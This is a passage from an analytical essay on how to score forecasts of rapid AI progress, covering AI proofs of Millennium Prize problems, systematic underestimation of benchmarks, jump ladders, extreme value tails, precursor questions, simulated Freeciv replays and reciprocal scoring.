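| 20.4% by 2030 (experts) | −0.23 | −1.59 | −0.63 |
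| 20.5% by 2030 (superforecasters) | −0.23 | −1.58 | −0.63 |
| 40% by 2030 (Mayland) | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.36 |

The forecasters in this table can't be ranked against each other, because their deadlines differ and a later deadline makes a "yes" more likely. The superforecasters who said 20.5% for 2030 might well have said less than 5% for 2026. Only the three forecasts for 2030 are for the same question. Among those, a "yes" would favour Mayland over the typical panelist by a factor of two, and would not favour experts or superforecasters over each other.

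To compare forecasts with different deadlines, one can convert each to an annual probability by assuming that the chance of a solution stays the same from year to year. The Metaculus forecast of 1% covered about seven and a half months, or roughly 1.6% a year. If Todd made the 7% forecast on joining LEAP in August 2025, it covered about 28 months, or 3.1% a year. The 5% forecast from summer 2026 covered only the second half of that year, so it corresponds to almost 10% a year, about three times the rate implied by the 7% forecast.

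For the surveys, the same assumption turns a median waiting time of m years into a probability within t years:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This formula closely matches two other results that Grace and colleagues report. Their respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, which was 24 years away, and a 10% chance by 2027. The formula gives 10.9% for 2027. For the automation of all occupations, the median was 93 years away and the forecast chance within 14 years was 10%, compared with 9.9% from the formula. Applied to the later survey's median of 2054, the formula gives a 2.3% chance of a mathematical solution per year and about 4.5% by the end of 2026.

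The yearly rates are therefore about 1.6% in November 2024, 2.3% in December 2024, 3.1% in August 2025 and 10% in summer 2026. The rate rose with each later forecast, but this may reflect what people had learned by then, so it is poor evidence that the later forecasters were more skilled. Forecasters were moving in the right direction, though too slowly to give the event even odds before it happened.

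### What counts as solving a problem

LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute interview that Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution therefore had to appear before the end of 2025 to count for the 2027 deadline. Mayland called the chance of that negligible and kept a forecast of 2%.

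Neither of the 2026 proofs can meet the two-year condition by the end of 2027, so the LEAP question should resolve to "no". Lower forecasts will then score better, even though AI has solved two of the problems. Todd calls the 7% estimate "woefully off" because it was too low, but if it was an answer to this question, its log score will be −0.073, worse than the −0.020 for Mayland's 2%.

The 2030 question could also resolve to "no". A proof published in a qualifying outlet in 2027 could satisfy the waiting period in 2029, but Mayland points out that the Poincaré conjecture took seven years to go from publication to an award. Panelists who said 20% may therefore have thought that AI would probably solve a problem in time but that the institute would probably not accept the solution by 2030. For example, a 60% chance of a solution and a one-in-three chance that it would then be accepted in time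 give a forecast of 20%. The score cannot separate a panelist's belief about the solution from their belief about its acceptance, but the panelists' written reasons could help to do so.

"Substantially assist" is a lower bar than "solve". Under LEAP's test, AI has substantially assisted if a panel of five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. The Riemann proof seems a natural example of assistance, because Alpöge worked with Claude. Whether it also counts as a problem solved *by* an AI system depends on how the two divided the work.

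Human involvement also complicates the Navier-Stokes case. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its attempt after receiving information about their work. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its public release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute matters for any question about how much the AI did on its own, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

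The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. The 17 million lines of Lean code would not count until a journal published a proof.

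The surveys of researchers use an easier criterion. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI became able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by September 2026 at the latest, and possibly up to a year earlier. The 2023 survey's median of about 2050 was therefore at least 24 years too late. Metaculus users had a median of October 2031 for the next solution by anyone, human or machine, which was wrong by about five years. They also gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next problem. Metaculus could therefore look badly wrong or fairly perceptive, depending on which of its questions one picks.

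So far, none of these forecasters has been ranked on a question that the Navier-Stokes proof officially resolved to "yes". The 2026 forecast is a single combined figure with no published rival. The LEAP question for 2030 is still open, though it may eventually allow individual panelists to be ranked. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave AI less than a 30% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave it more than 81%. A "yes" by 2040 would favour a forecast of 81% over one of 30% by a factor of 2.7.

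### Do forecasters of AI keep making the same mistake?

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well in other fields. Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, researchers and the public had also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off.

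The clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on it by the end of 2026. Murphy and colleagues report that, for 2030, the median expert expected 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

If the 2030 question counts the best score achieved by then, the final figure is already certain to lie between 94% and 100%. The median expert will be at least 19 percentage points too low, and the median member of the public at least 44 points too low. Todd's 2030 forecast of 97% will be wrong by at most 3 points, but Todd's 2026 forecast will be wrong by at least 62, mainly because the rise came so early.

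Progress also outpaced forecasts on other measures. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

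These forecasters mainly underestimated what AI can do and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd predicted annualised revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high. The people with the most aggressive forecasts did not underestimate progress. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and events have moved at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

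All this is evidence of a systematic error, and someone who accepts it would raise the next low forecast about AI. But Alexander also reports that some experts see no problem. Even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised. If forty independent events each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is an 87% chance that at least one occurs, and that one will attract the most attention.

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, solving a Millennium Prize Problem had the latest median date, so choosing it after the event picks out one of the largest possible errors. A fair test of the researchers would score all 39 tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a house. However, the survey already included the milestone, though people paid more attention to it after AI reached it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists would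 have named AI solutions to Clay problems as a sign that it was time to worry.

Annual surveys that collect forecasts on a fixed set of questions reduce this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such survey, in which AI Digest asked people to predict the coming year's progress. Anyone looking for a systematic error should score every question in such a survey, whether or not the result was surprising.

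Counting misses separately also overstates the evidence if they share a cause. Todd gives two reasons for having put the chance of a Millennium solution at only 7%. Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to approach the maximum so quickly, and expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new ideas. Because of the first reason, the FrontierMath and Millennium misses are partly the same mistake.

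Suppose five results were all surprising because AI progressed quickly, and none would have been surprising if it had progressed slowly. A forecaster gave rapid progress a 10% chance, and a critic says the chance was 50%. If the results depend entirely on the speed of progress, together they favour the critic by a factor of five. Treating them as independent would raise this to 5⁵, or 3,125. The Olympiad gold medal would add little evidence if it also resulted from that rapid progress.

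The Riemann hypothesis raises a similar difficulty. If solutions arrived independently at a constant rate that gives a 5% chance of at least one in half a year, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 800. Treating the two solutions as independent would overstate the error in the 5% forecast, because both proofs followed rapid progress in AI mathematics and Alpöge had also been working on problems close to Navier-Stokes. Once the first solution had appeared, the second was much less surprising.

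The strongest evidence for a systematic error would be underestimates that continue after forecasters have learned about earlier ones. A shared cause can explain five misses in forecasts made on the same day, but it is a weaker explanation when people see those misses, revise their forecasts and are again too low. The 5% forecast dates from summer 2026, after AI had beaten many of the forecasts for 2025, so it is more than a repeat of the earlier mistake. However, Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting two errors by the end of 2025. Those errors were expecting progress to return to its earlier, slower trend and misjudging how growth on a logarithmic curve affects benchmark scores.

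The record of AI forecasts gives some reason to suspect that many people have been too slow to raise their estimates, but a few years of errors in the same direction can't show how large the correction should be. If well-calibrated forecasters had an even chance of being too low or too high each year, they would be too low three years running one time in eight. The Navier-Stokes proof was four times as likely under a 20% forecast as under a 5% forecast, so an observer who started at even odds between the two would become 80% confident in the higher one.

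### A jump or a continuing trend

The Navier-Stokes proof surprised the people who produced it. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI gave a new model all six open problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had resolved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The model had been in training only since late August and was much better at mathematics than the company's GPT-6 Astra. If people with access to the model did not expect success a week earlier, an outsider's low forecast that summer was not necessarily careless.

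A surprising solution is not necessarily a jump, though, because a jump is a departure from a trend and a solution to one problem has no trend of its own. Steady improvement can also produce a sudden solution when it passes the level that a problem requires. If a problem needed an ability a thousand times greater than today's on some scale, AI would need about ten doublings to reach it. That would take 5.8 years with a doubling time of 210 days, or three years with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate would be surprised by a solution after three years, even if progress had been steady.

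The events before September look more like fast, steady progress. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that during the previous year AI had contributed substantially to solving dozens of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, carried out publishable doctoral-level research and formally verified two proofs that had won Fields Medals. Aaronson describes a build-up that began with AlphaGo, the Go-playing system of a decade ago, and sped up in the summer and autumn of 2026. Todd says that AI progress stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, and that many forecasters had expected it to slow.

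The date of the proof also depended on a decision to spend money. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI increased its effort from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours at a cost of millions of dollars. The same model might have produced the proof in October if the company had started a month later, or no proof at all if the budget had been much smaller. A yes-or-no question about whether AI will solve the problem therefore measures ability, spending and the choice of problem together.

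Even so, progress sped up more than most people expected. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, and METR's doubling time for software tasks fell from roughly 135 days in 2025 to about 110 days by November 2026. The shorter doubling time means that progress on those tasks became about a quarter faster, which is far less than the speedup needed to make several years of progress in a few months. The FrontierMath rise is harder to interpret because scores cannot exceed 100%.

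A forecaster who gave a high probability to AI solving a prize problem in 2026 may have expected steady progress and considered a sudden leap very unlikely. Another may have given it a low probability because they expected AI to stall for years and then improve abruptly. The Navier-Stokes proof favours the first forecaster on this question, but it does not show that they are better at forecasting jumps.

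## Smaller jumps and early signs as substitutes for the extreme event

A jump may be decades away, but smaller departures from trend are more common. Evaluators could score forecasts of these smaller departures and use the results to judge the same people's forecasts of larger ones. They could also score forecasts of events likely to come before a jump, or replay rare events in a simulated world.

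### A ladder of thresholds

A ladder is a set of questions about increasingly large departures from trend, such as gains of two, five and ten times the usual amount. METR's time horizon could serve as the measure. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by 0.83 doublings a quarter, or a factor of 1.8. A quarterly gain ten times the usual size would be 8.3 doublings, or 30 months of ordinary progress in three months.

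The last two columns give the probabilities that two invented forecasters, one cautious and one bold, assign to a gain of at least the listed size in any one quarter.

| Gain in one quarter | Ordinary progress it equals | Horizon after the quarter | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 months | 48 hours | | |
| Twofold | 6 months | 86 hours | 5% | 15% |
| Fivefold | 15 months | 485 hours | 0.1% | 3% |
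| Tenfold | 30 months | 8,700 hours | 0.001% | 1% |

Each forecast for a tenfold gain is a product of three probabilities:

P(tenfold) = P(twofold) × P(fivefold, given twofold) × P(tenfold, given fivefold)

For the cautious forecaster this is 5% × 2% × 1%, and for the bold one 15% × 20% × 33%. Suppose that over the next 20 quarters three gains are at least twofold and none reaches fivefold. Getting three twofold gains is 4.1 times as probable under the bold forecasts. But the cautious forecaster gave each of those gains a 98% chance of stopping short of fivefold, and the bold one gave 80%, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 2.2. No gain was large enough to test the last factor, on which the two disagree most.

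Testing forecasters on smaller jumps still takes a long time. If one of the two forecasters is exactly right, it takes about 52 quarters, or 13 years, to tell 5% from 15% with the error rates used earlier. If the bold forecaster is right about tenfold gains, it takes 40 years to have an 80% chance of seeing one. Smaller jumps happen more often, but forecasters also disagree less about them. Using several AI measures at once would shorten the wait only to the extent that they don't rise together.

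### Noise, changing tasks and unequal steps

Measurement error alone could produce an apparent twofold gain. An 86-hour horizon would be only 1.8 times its trend value, while the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that very long tasks are scarce and that their human completion times are more often guesses. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

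From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The newer tasks extend that range, but a horizon of 8,700 hours is more than four years of full-time work. Researchers probably could not time people on enough tasks of that length to confirm a tenfold gain.

New tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. That makes the usual quarterly gain about 25% larger, so some gains that were twice the usual size by the old estimate no longer are. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found more stable doubling times, but it varied the human completion times, not the tasks.

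The difficulty of multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also depends on where the horizon starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that passes through the easier range appears to jump even if its ability has grown at the usual pace.

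A gain on METR's tasks may also fail to show up in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work at two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicts a large gain on tests may be wrong about its practical effects, and the ladder would not reveal the error.

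### Extending a fitted tail

Engineers who design sea walls face a similar problem, since they need the probability of a flood higher than any on record. Extreme value theory provides a method. Choose a high threshold u, collect the observations above it, and fit a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. In the mid-1970s Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved that for a wide class of distributions these excesses approach the generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

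P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ controls how fast the probabilities fall. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp[−(x − u)/σ]. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/ξ. Multiplying the result by the share of observations above u gives the probability of exceeding x in any one period.

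Let X be a quarterly gain, measured in multiples of the usual gain. Suppose the threshold is 2, 15% of quarters exceed it, and σ is 1.

| Shape ξ | Chance of more than 3 times the usual gain | More than 5 times | More than 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.9% | 0.15% | 0 |
| 0 | 5.5% | 0.75% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The four curves give nearly the same probabilities just above the threshold, where data would accumulate first, but their probabilities for a tenfold gain range from zero to 1 in 167. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of observations above the threshold. When ξ is zero, reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires 100 such observations. With a 15% chance of one each quarter, collecting them would take about 167 years. The method could help a forecaster turn beliefs about small gains into a consistent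 forecast for large ones, but there isn't yet enough AI data to determine the shape of the tail.

### If larger jumps have a different cause

Extrapolating a tail assumes that the same process produces both small and large departures. This is often reasonable for floods, since extreme and moderate storms follow the same physics. The assumption fails if the largest values come from a separate process that has left little or no trace in the data.

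AI that speeds up its own development could be a process of this kind. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon made AI research 10% faster. The doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 3.3, then 3.0, and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so something would have to slow the process before then. If nothing slowed it for the first three years, the quarter beginning around month 19 would bring twice as many doublings as a quarter at the original pace, the one beginning around month 30 five times as many, and the one beginning around month 34 ten times as many. A tail fitted to the first year and a half would assign almost no probability to that tenfold gain.

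The ladder would at least give some warning here, because the twofold gain would come 15 months before the tenfold one. A faster or more abrupt process would give less warning.

There is evidence that the loop has started. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders cannot easily check the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

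The ladder is also harder to use if the rate of progress doubles. If evaluators fix the usual gain at the earlier rate, every quarter's gain is twice the usual one, and a forecaster who predicted the acceleration gets credit for it repeatedly. If they keep updating the trend, the doubled gains become the usual ones, and the forecaster soon stops getting credit.

### How often technologies have jumped

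The history of other technologies provides a base rate for jumps, but the rate depends heavily on how we define a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of at least 100 years large. It calls them robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

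AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty had a discontinuity of at least ten years of progress, and twelve had a large, robust one. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable delivered about 2,000 years of progress in message speed. The two AI cases were the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet. Neither had a discontinuity above ten years, though AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier results. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

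Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. If AI systems set eight records a year, the chance of a jump in a given year is 0.1% based on the first figure and about 11% based on the second. Two forecasters who start from the same historical study could therefore disagree by a factor of about a hundred.

Neither figure applies directly to AI, because a jump measured in years of progress has to be much larger in a fast-moving field. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion. The tenfold gain on the ladder would arrive only 27 months early and not count even as moderate.

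Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings, but in none of the six that measured how well a product served its purpose. The time horizon seems closer to the second kind of measure, which would favour a lower base rate, but six trends are little evidence.

A later article, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that a change in the growth rate is often more fundamental than the jump itself. For example, the record for building height jumped with Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser, and later pyramids were even taller. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before a breakthrough in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin per year after it.

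Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern in recent AI progress. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise and then a trend two to three times as steep.

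This is the closest thing to a jump in the AI data, and it suggests that a new method can change both the level and the rate of progress. However, several accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the one-off rise is less certain than the acceleration. All three measures also concern programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which limits models to five attempts without outside tools. But that measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

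Evaluators could add changes of rate to the ladder by asking for the probability that the doubling time will halve within a year and stay that low for another year. Forecasters who expect feedback between AI and research to cause a jump should give this a higher probability than those who expect a single lucky discovery to cause one.

### Scoring what comes before a jump

Forecasters who disagree about a jump may also disagree about what will happen first. A conditional forecast states the probability of one event if another occurs. For a jump J and a possible precursor X, the overall probability is

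P(J) = P(X) × P(J, given X) + P(not X) × P(J, given not X)

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% probability of a jump within the year and another gives 20%. The early sign is an independent finding, by June, that AI has doubled the speed of AI research.

| | Low forecaster | High forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the precursor | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of a jump if it occurs | 1% | 33% |
| Chance of a jump if it does not | 0% | 0.5% |
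| Overall chance of a jump | 0.1% | 20% |

An observer who considers the two forecasters equally likely to be right starts with a 10% probability of a jump. If the finding appears, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the high forecaster is right by 60/10. This raises the observer's confidence in that forecaster to 86% and the probability of a jump to 28%. If June passes without the finding, the rule multiplies the odds by 40/90, which lowers confidence in the high forecaster to 31% and the probability of a jump to 0.15%. The precursor provides useful evidence in six months, while the jump question alone might take decades.

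This calculation assumes that whoever is right about the precursor is also right about what follows it. The low forecaster could reply that the precursor was a surprise but still makes a jump only 1% likely. If the observer judges the two questions separately, the precursor is evidence only of who forecast it better. The observer would then average the two conditional forecasts, 1% and 33%, and get 17% instead of 28%. The assumption can be tested only with cases in which the precursor occurred and the observer can check whether a jump followed.

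Davidson drew the same distinction in response to the real METR report. The report moved Davidson strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an ever-faster acceleration afterwards. Davidson thought a twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that such a shortage could still appear later. A precursor can also fail to appear, as happened with the eight-hour time horizon that ryan_greenblatt had considered possible by August 2025. Its absence was evidence against the fastest scenarios, but nobody can calculate how strong that evidence was without a stated probability.

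A good precursor has an uncertain outcome that would change the forecast of the jump. One measure of this is the expected squared change in the observer's probability of the jump, which equals the expected improvement in the Brier score for the jump question. In the example it is 0.018 if each forecaster is right or wrong about everything, and 0.006 if the observer judges the link separately. If both forecasters give a precursor the same probability, its outcome can't help rank them, though it can still be informative about the jump.

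Finding good precursors is itself a forecasting task. The benchmark *CruxBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can propose such precursors, which it calls cruxes. If the question is whether the United States will enter a recession within two years, one candidate crux is whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink within six months.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp what a conditional is. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition isn't met. Evaluators similarly can't score a forecast of what follows a precursor if the precursor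 never occurs.

A precursor can serve as an early sign of a jump without causing it. Heavy spending on data centres, for example, might come before a jump because it makes one possible, or because investors have seen early results and expect one. The difference matters to a government that wants to know whether limiting data centres would prevent a jump.

### Replaying rare events in a simulated world

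In a computer game, an evaluator can reload a saved position and play the future again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations, here run by computer players, build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on the world at turn 60 and predict what it will look like between turns 90 and 270. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, across 11 worlds.

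Because the researchers control the game, they can score questions that would have no answer in the real world. They copied saved games, gave one civilisation 500 extra gold or a new form of government, and compared forecasts with what happened in the altered world. They can also collect many examples of sudden collapse. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell below a model's 10th-percentile forecast.

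Lee and colleagues propose going further by replaying the same starting position many times with different random numbers. This would replace a single yes or no with a frequency close to the true probability. In 10,000 replays, a 2% event would happen about 200 times and a 0.1% event about ten times, so two forecasters who gave those numbers would be easy to rank. They would still need to forecast from many starting positions, since a forecaster could guess one probability correctly by luck.

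It is less clear that forecasters who predict rare events well in Freeciv would also do so for AI. Across 30 models, rankings on the game's yes-or-no questions correlated moderately (0.43) with rankings on real questions from ForecastBench. But the game rankings had a similar correlation with general capability, and neither figure concerns rare events specifically. In a small pilot, ten people's combined forecasts did about as well as giving every answer equal probability. Lee and colleagues also caution that the game's computer players don't adapt as people would and that its rules are fixed. Replaying the game therefore can't produce kinds of events that the rules leave out.

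Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, provide some evidence that a forecasting weakness transfers. They asked language models for whole distributions and compared each model's CRPS with its general capability. On Freeciv questions, more capable models did better 30 turns ahead (a correlation of 0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42). They had extrapolated the rapid growth, so their upper estimates were far too high when war or collapse ended it. Simulated epidemics produced the same reversal, but a series with steady linear growth and similar crashes did not.

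The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. The measles data are the most convincing because the researchers did not select outbreaks by how they ended. The data cover 1,339 seasons in individual US states and territories from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast measles better than less capable ones two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal.

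These results also show how ladders can mislead. On the Freeciv yes-or-no questions, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.45, but their long-range distributions were worse. An evaluator who ranked the models at a moderate threshold and assumed the same order held for extreme values would have put many of them in the wrong order.

AI progress has the same explosive growth, but a capability jump would break the trend upwards instead of downwards. In the measles data, the more capable models gave high upper estimates, which came closer to the actual peaks in severe seasons but lost points in the many mild ones. If the same models forecast AI progress, they might score worse than cautious forecasters in every ordinary year and better in the year of a jump.

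## Scores that need no outcome

A forecaster can't collect a prize after a large enough catastrophe. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for the forecast only after the quarter ends, a bankruptcy cancels the payment, so the forecaster does best by saying 0% whatever the risk. A forecaster who expects an AI jump to make money or reputation worthless has the same incentive. Several methods avoid this problem by scoring forecasts immediately, mostly by comparing them with other people's forecasts.

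### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, splitting them into separate groups and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. The method also works for questions nobody will ever be able to answer, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

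Whether forecasters do best by answering honestly depends on what they expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that the forecasters know at least one of them always works carefully, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. However, careful forecasters of AI risk have reached very different numbers.

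Karger and colleagues also describe a model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. A forecaster who states f loses α(f − truth)² for being wrong and π(f − average of the others)² for disagreeing. The best forecast is then

f = [α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others] / (α + π)

(The paper leaves out the division.) In the model, each forecaster's only information is one private, unbiased clue. That clue is therefore also their best guess of the others' average, so they do best by stating it honestly.

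Shared public information changes this result. Suppose an honest forecaster would give the private clue a weight of w and the public information a weight of 1 − w. If the others put a weight of k on their own clues, the forecaster expects their average to reflect the forecaster's own clue with a weight of only kw. Everyone is then doing their best when k = (αw + πkw)/(α + π), or

k = αw / [α + π(1 − w)]

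When w is one half, forecasters give their clues a weight of one third if the prize matters to them as much as the truth. The weight falls to 9% if the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, and to zero if only the prize matters. For an AI jump, the public information is that none has happened yet, and a private clue might be the performance of an unreleased model. Strong rewards for agreement would encourage people with such clues to leave them out of their forecasts.

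Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But someone who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median, and members' chances of finding it aren't independent when a company keeps its results secret. To prevent laziness and cheating, Karger and colleagues suggest making members explain their forecasts to their team and keeping the teams' membership anonymous.

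### Two experiments

The first experiment tested whether people forecast as well under reciprocal scoring as when they are scored on outcomes. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. The researchers told each participant, at random, that they would be judged by a Brier score, by how well they predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or not at all. The five best participants in each of the two scored groups won $100. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

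The table gives the median participant's accuracy in standard deviations above the control group's average. The control group's median is above zero because a few very bad forecasts pulled down its average.

| Group | Accuracy of middle estimates | Accuracy of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy reward | 0.34 | 0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 0.52 | 0.51 | 44 minutes |
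| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 0.87 | 0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the two rewarded groups were equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the second measure, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier score group (p = 0.03). That measure is flawed because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of a forecaster's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster could improve their expected score by giving the same number for all five, so the difference is weak evidence of which group forecast the whole range better.

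Lehmann points out that the experiment did not use the full method. Participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of better forecasters. The researchers scored that panel on outcomes, so aiming for the truth was a sensible way to match it. Two equally skilled groups trying to match each other might behave differently. The questions also concerned ordinary events less than a month away.

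The second experiment, in August 2020, did use two groups, each with about a dozen top forecasters. Both groups estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how each of 13 policies would change the number. The groups did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and their reports differed from their beliefs by an average of 15%.

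The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy estimates this way, because the policies did not take effect as described. Agreement between the teams shows that the method gives stable answers, but people who read the same news and epidemiological models could also agree on wrong ones.

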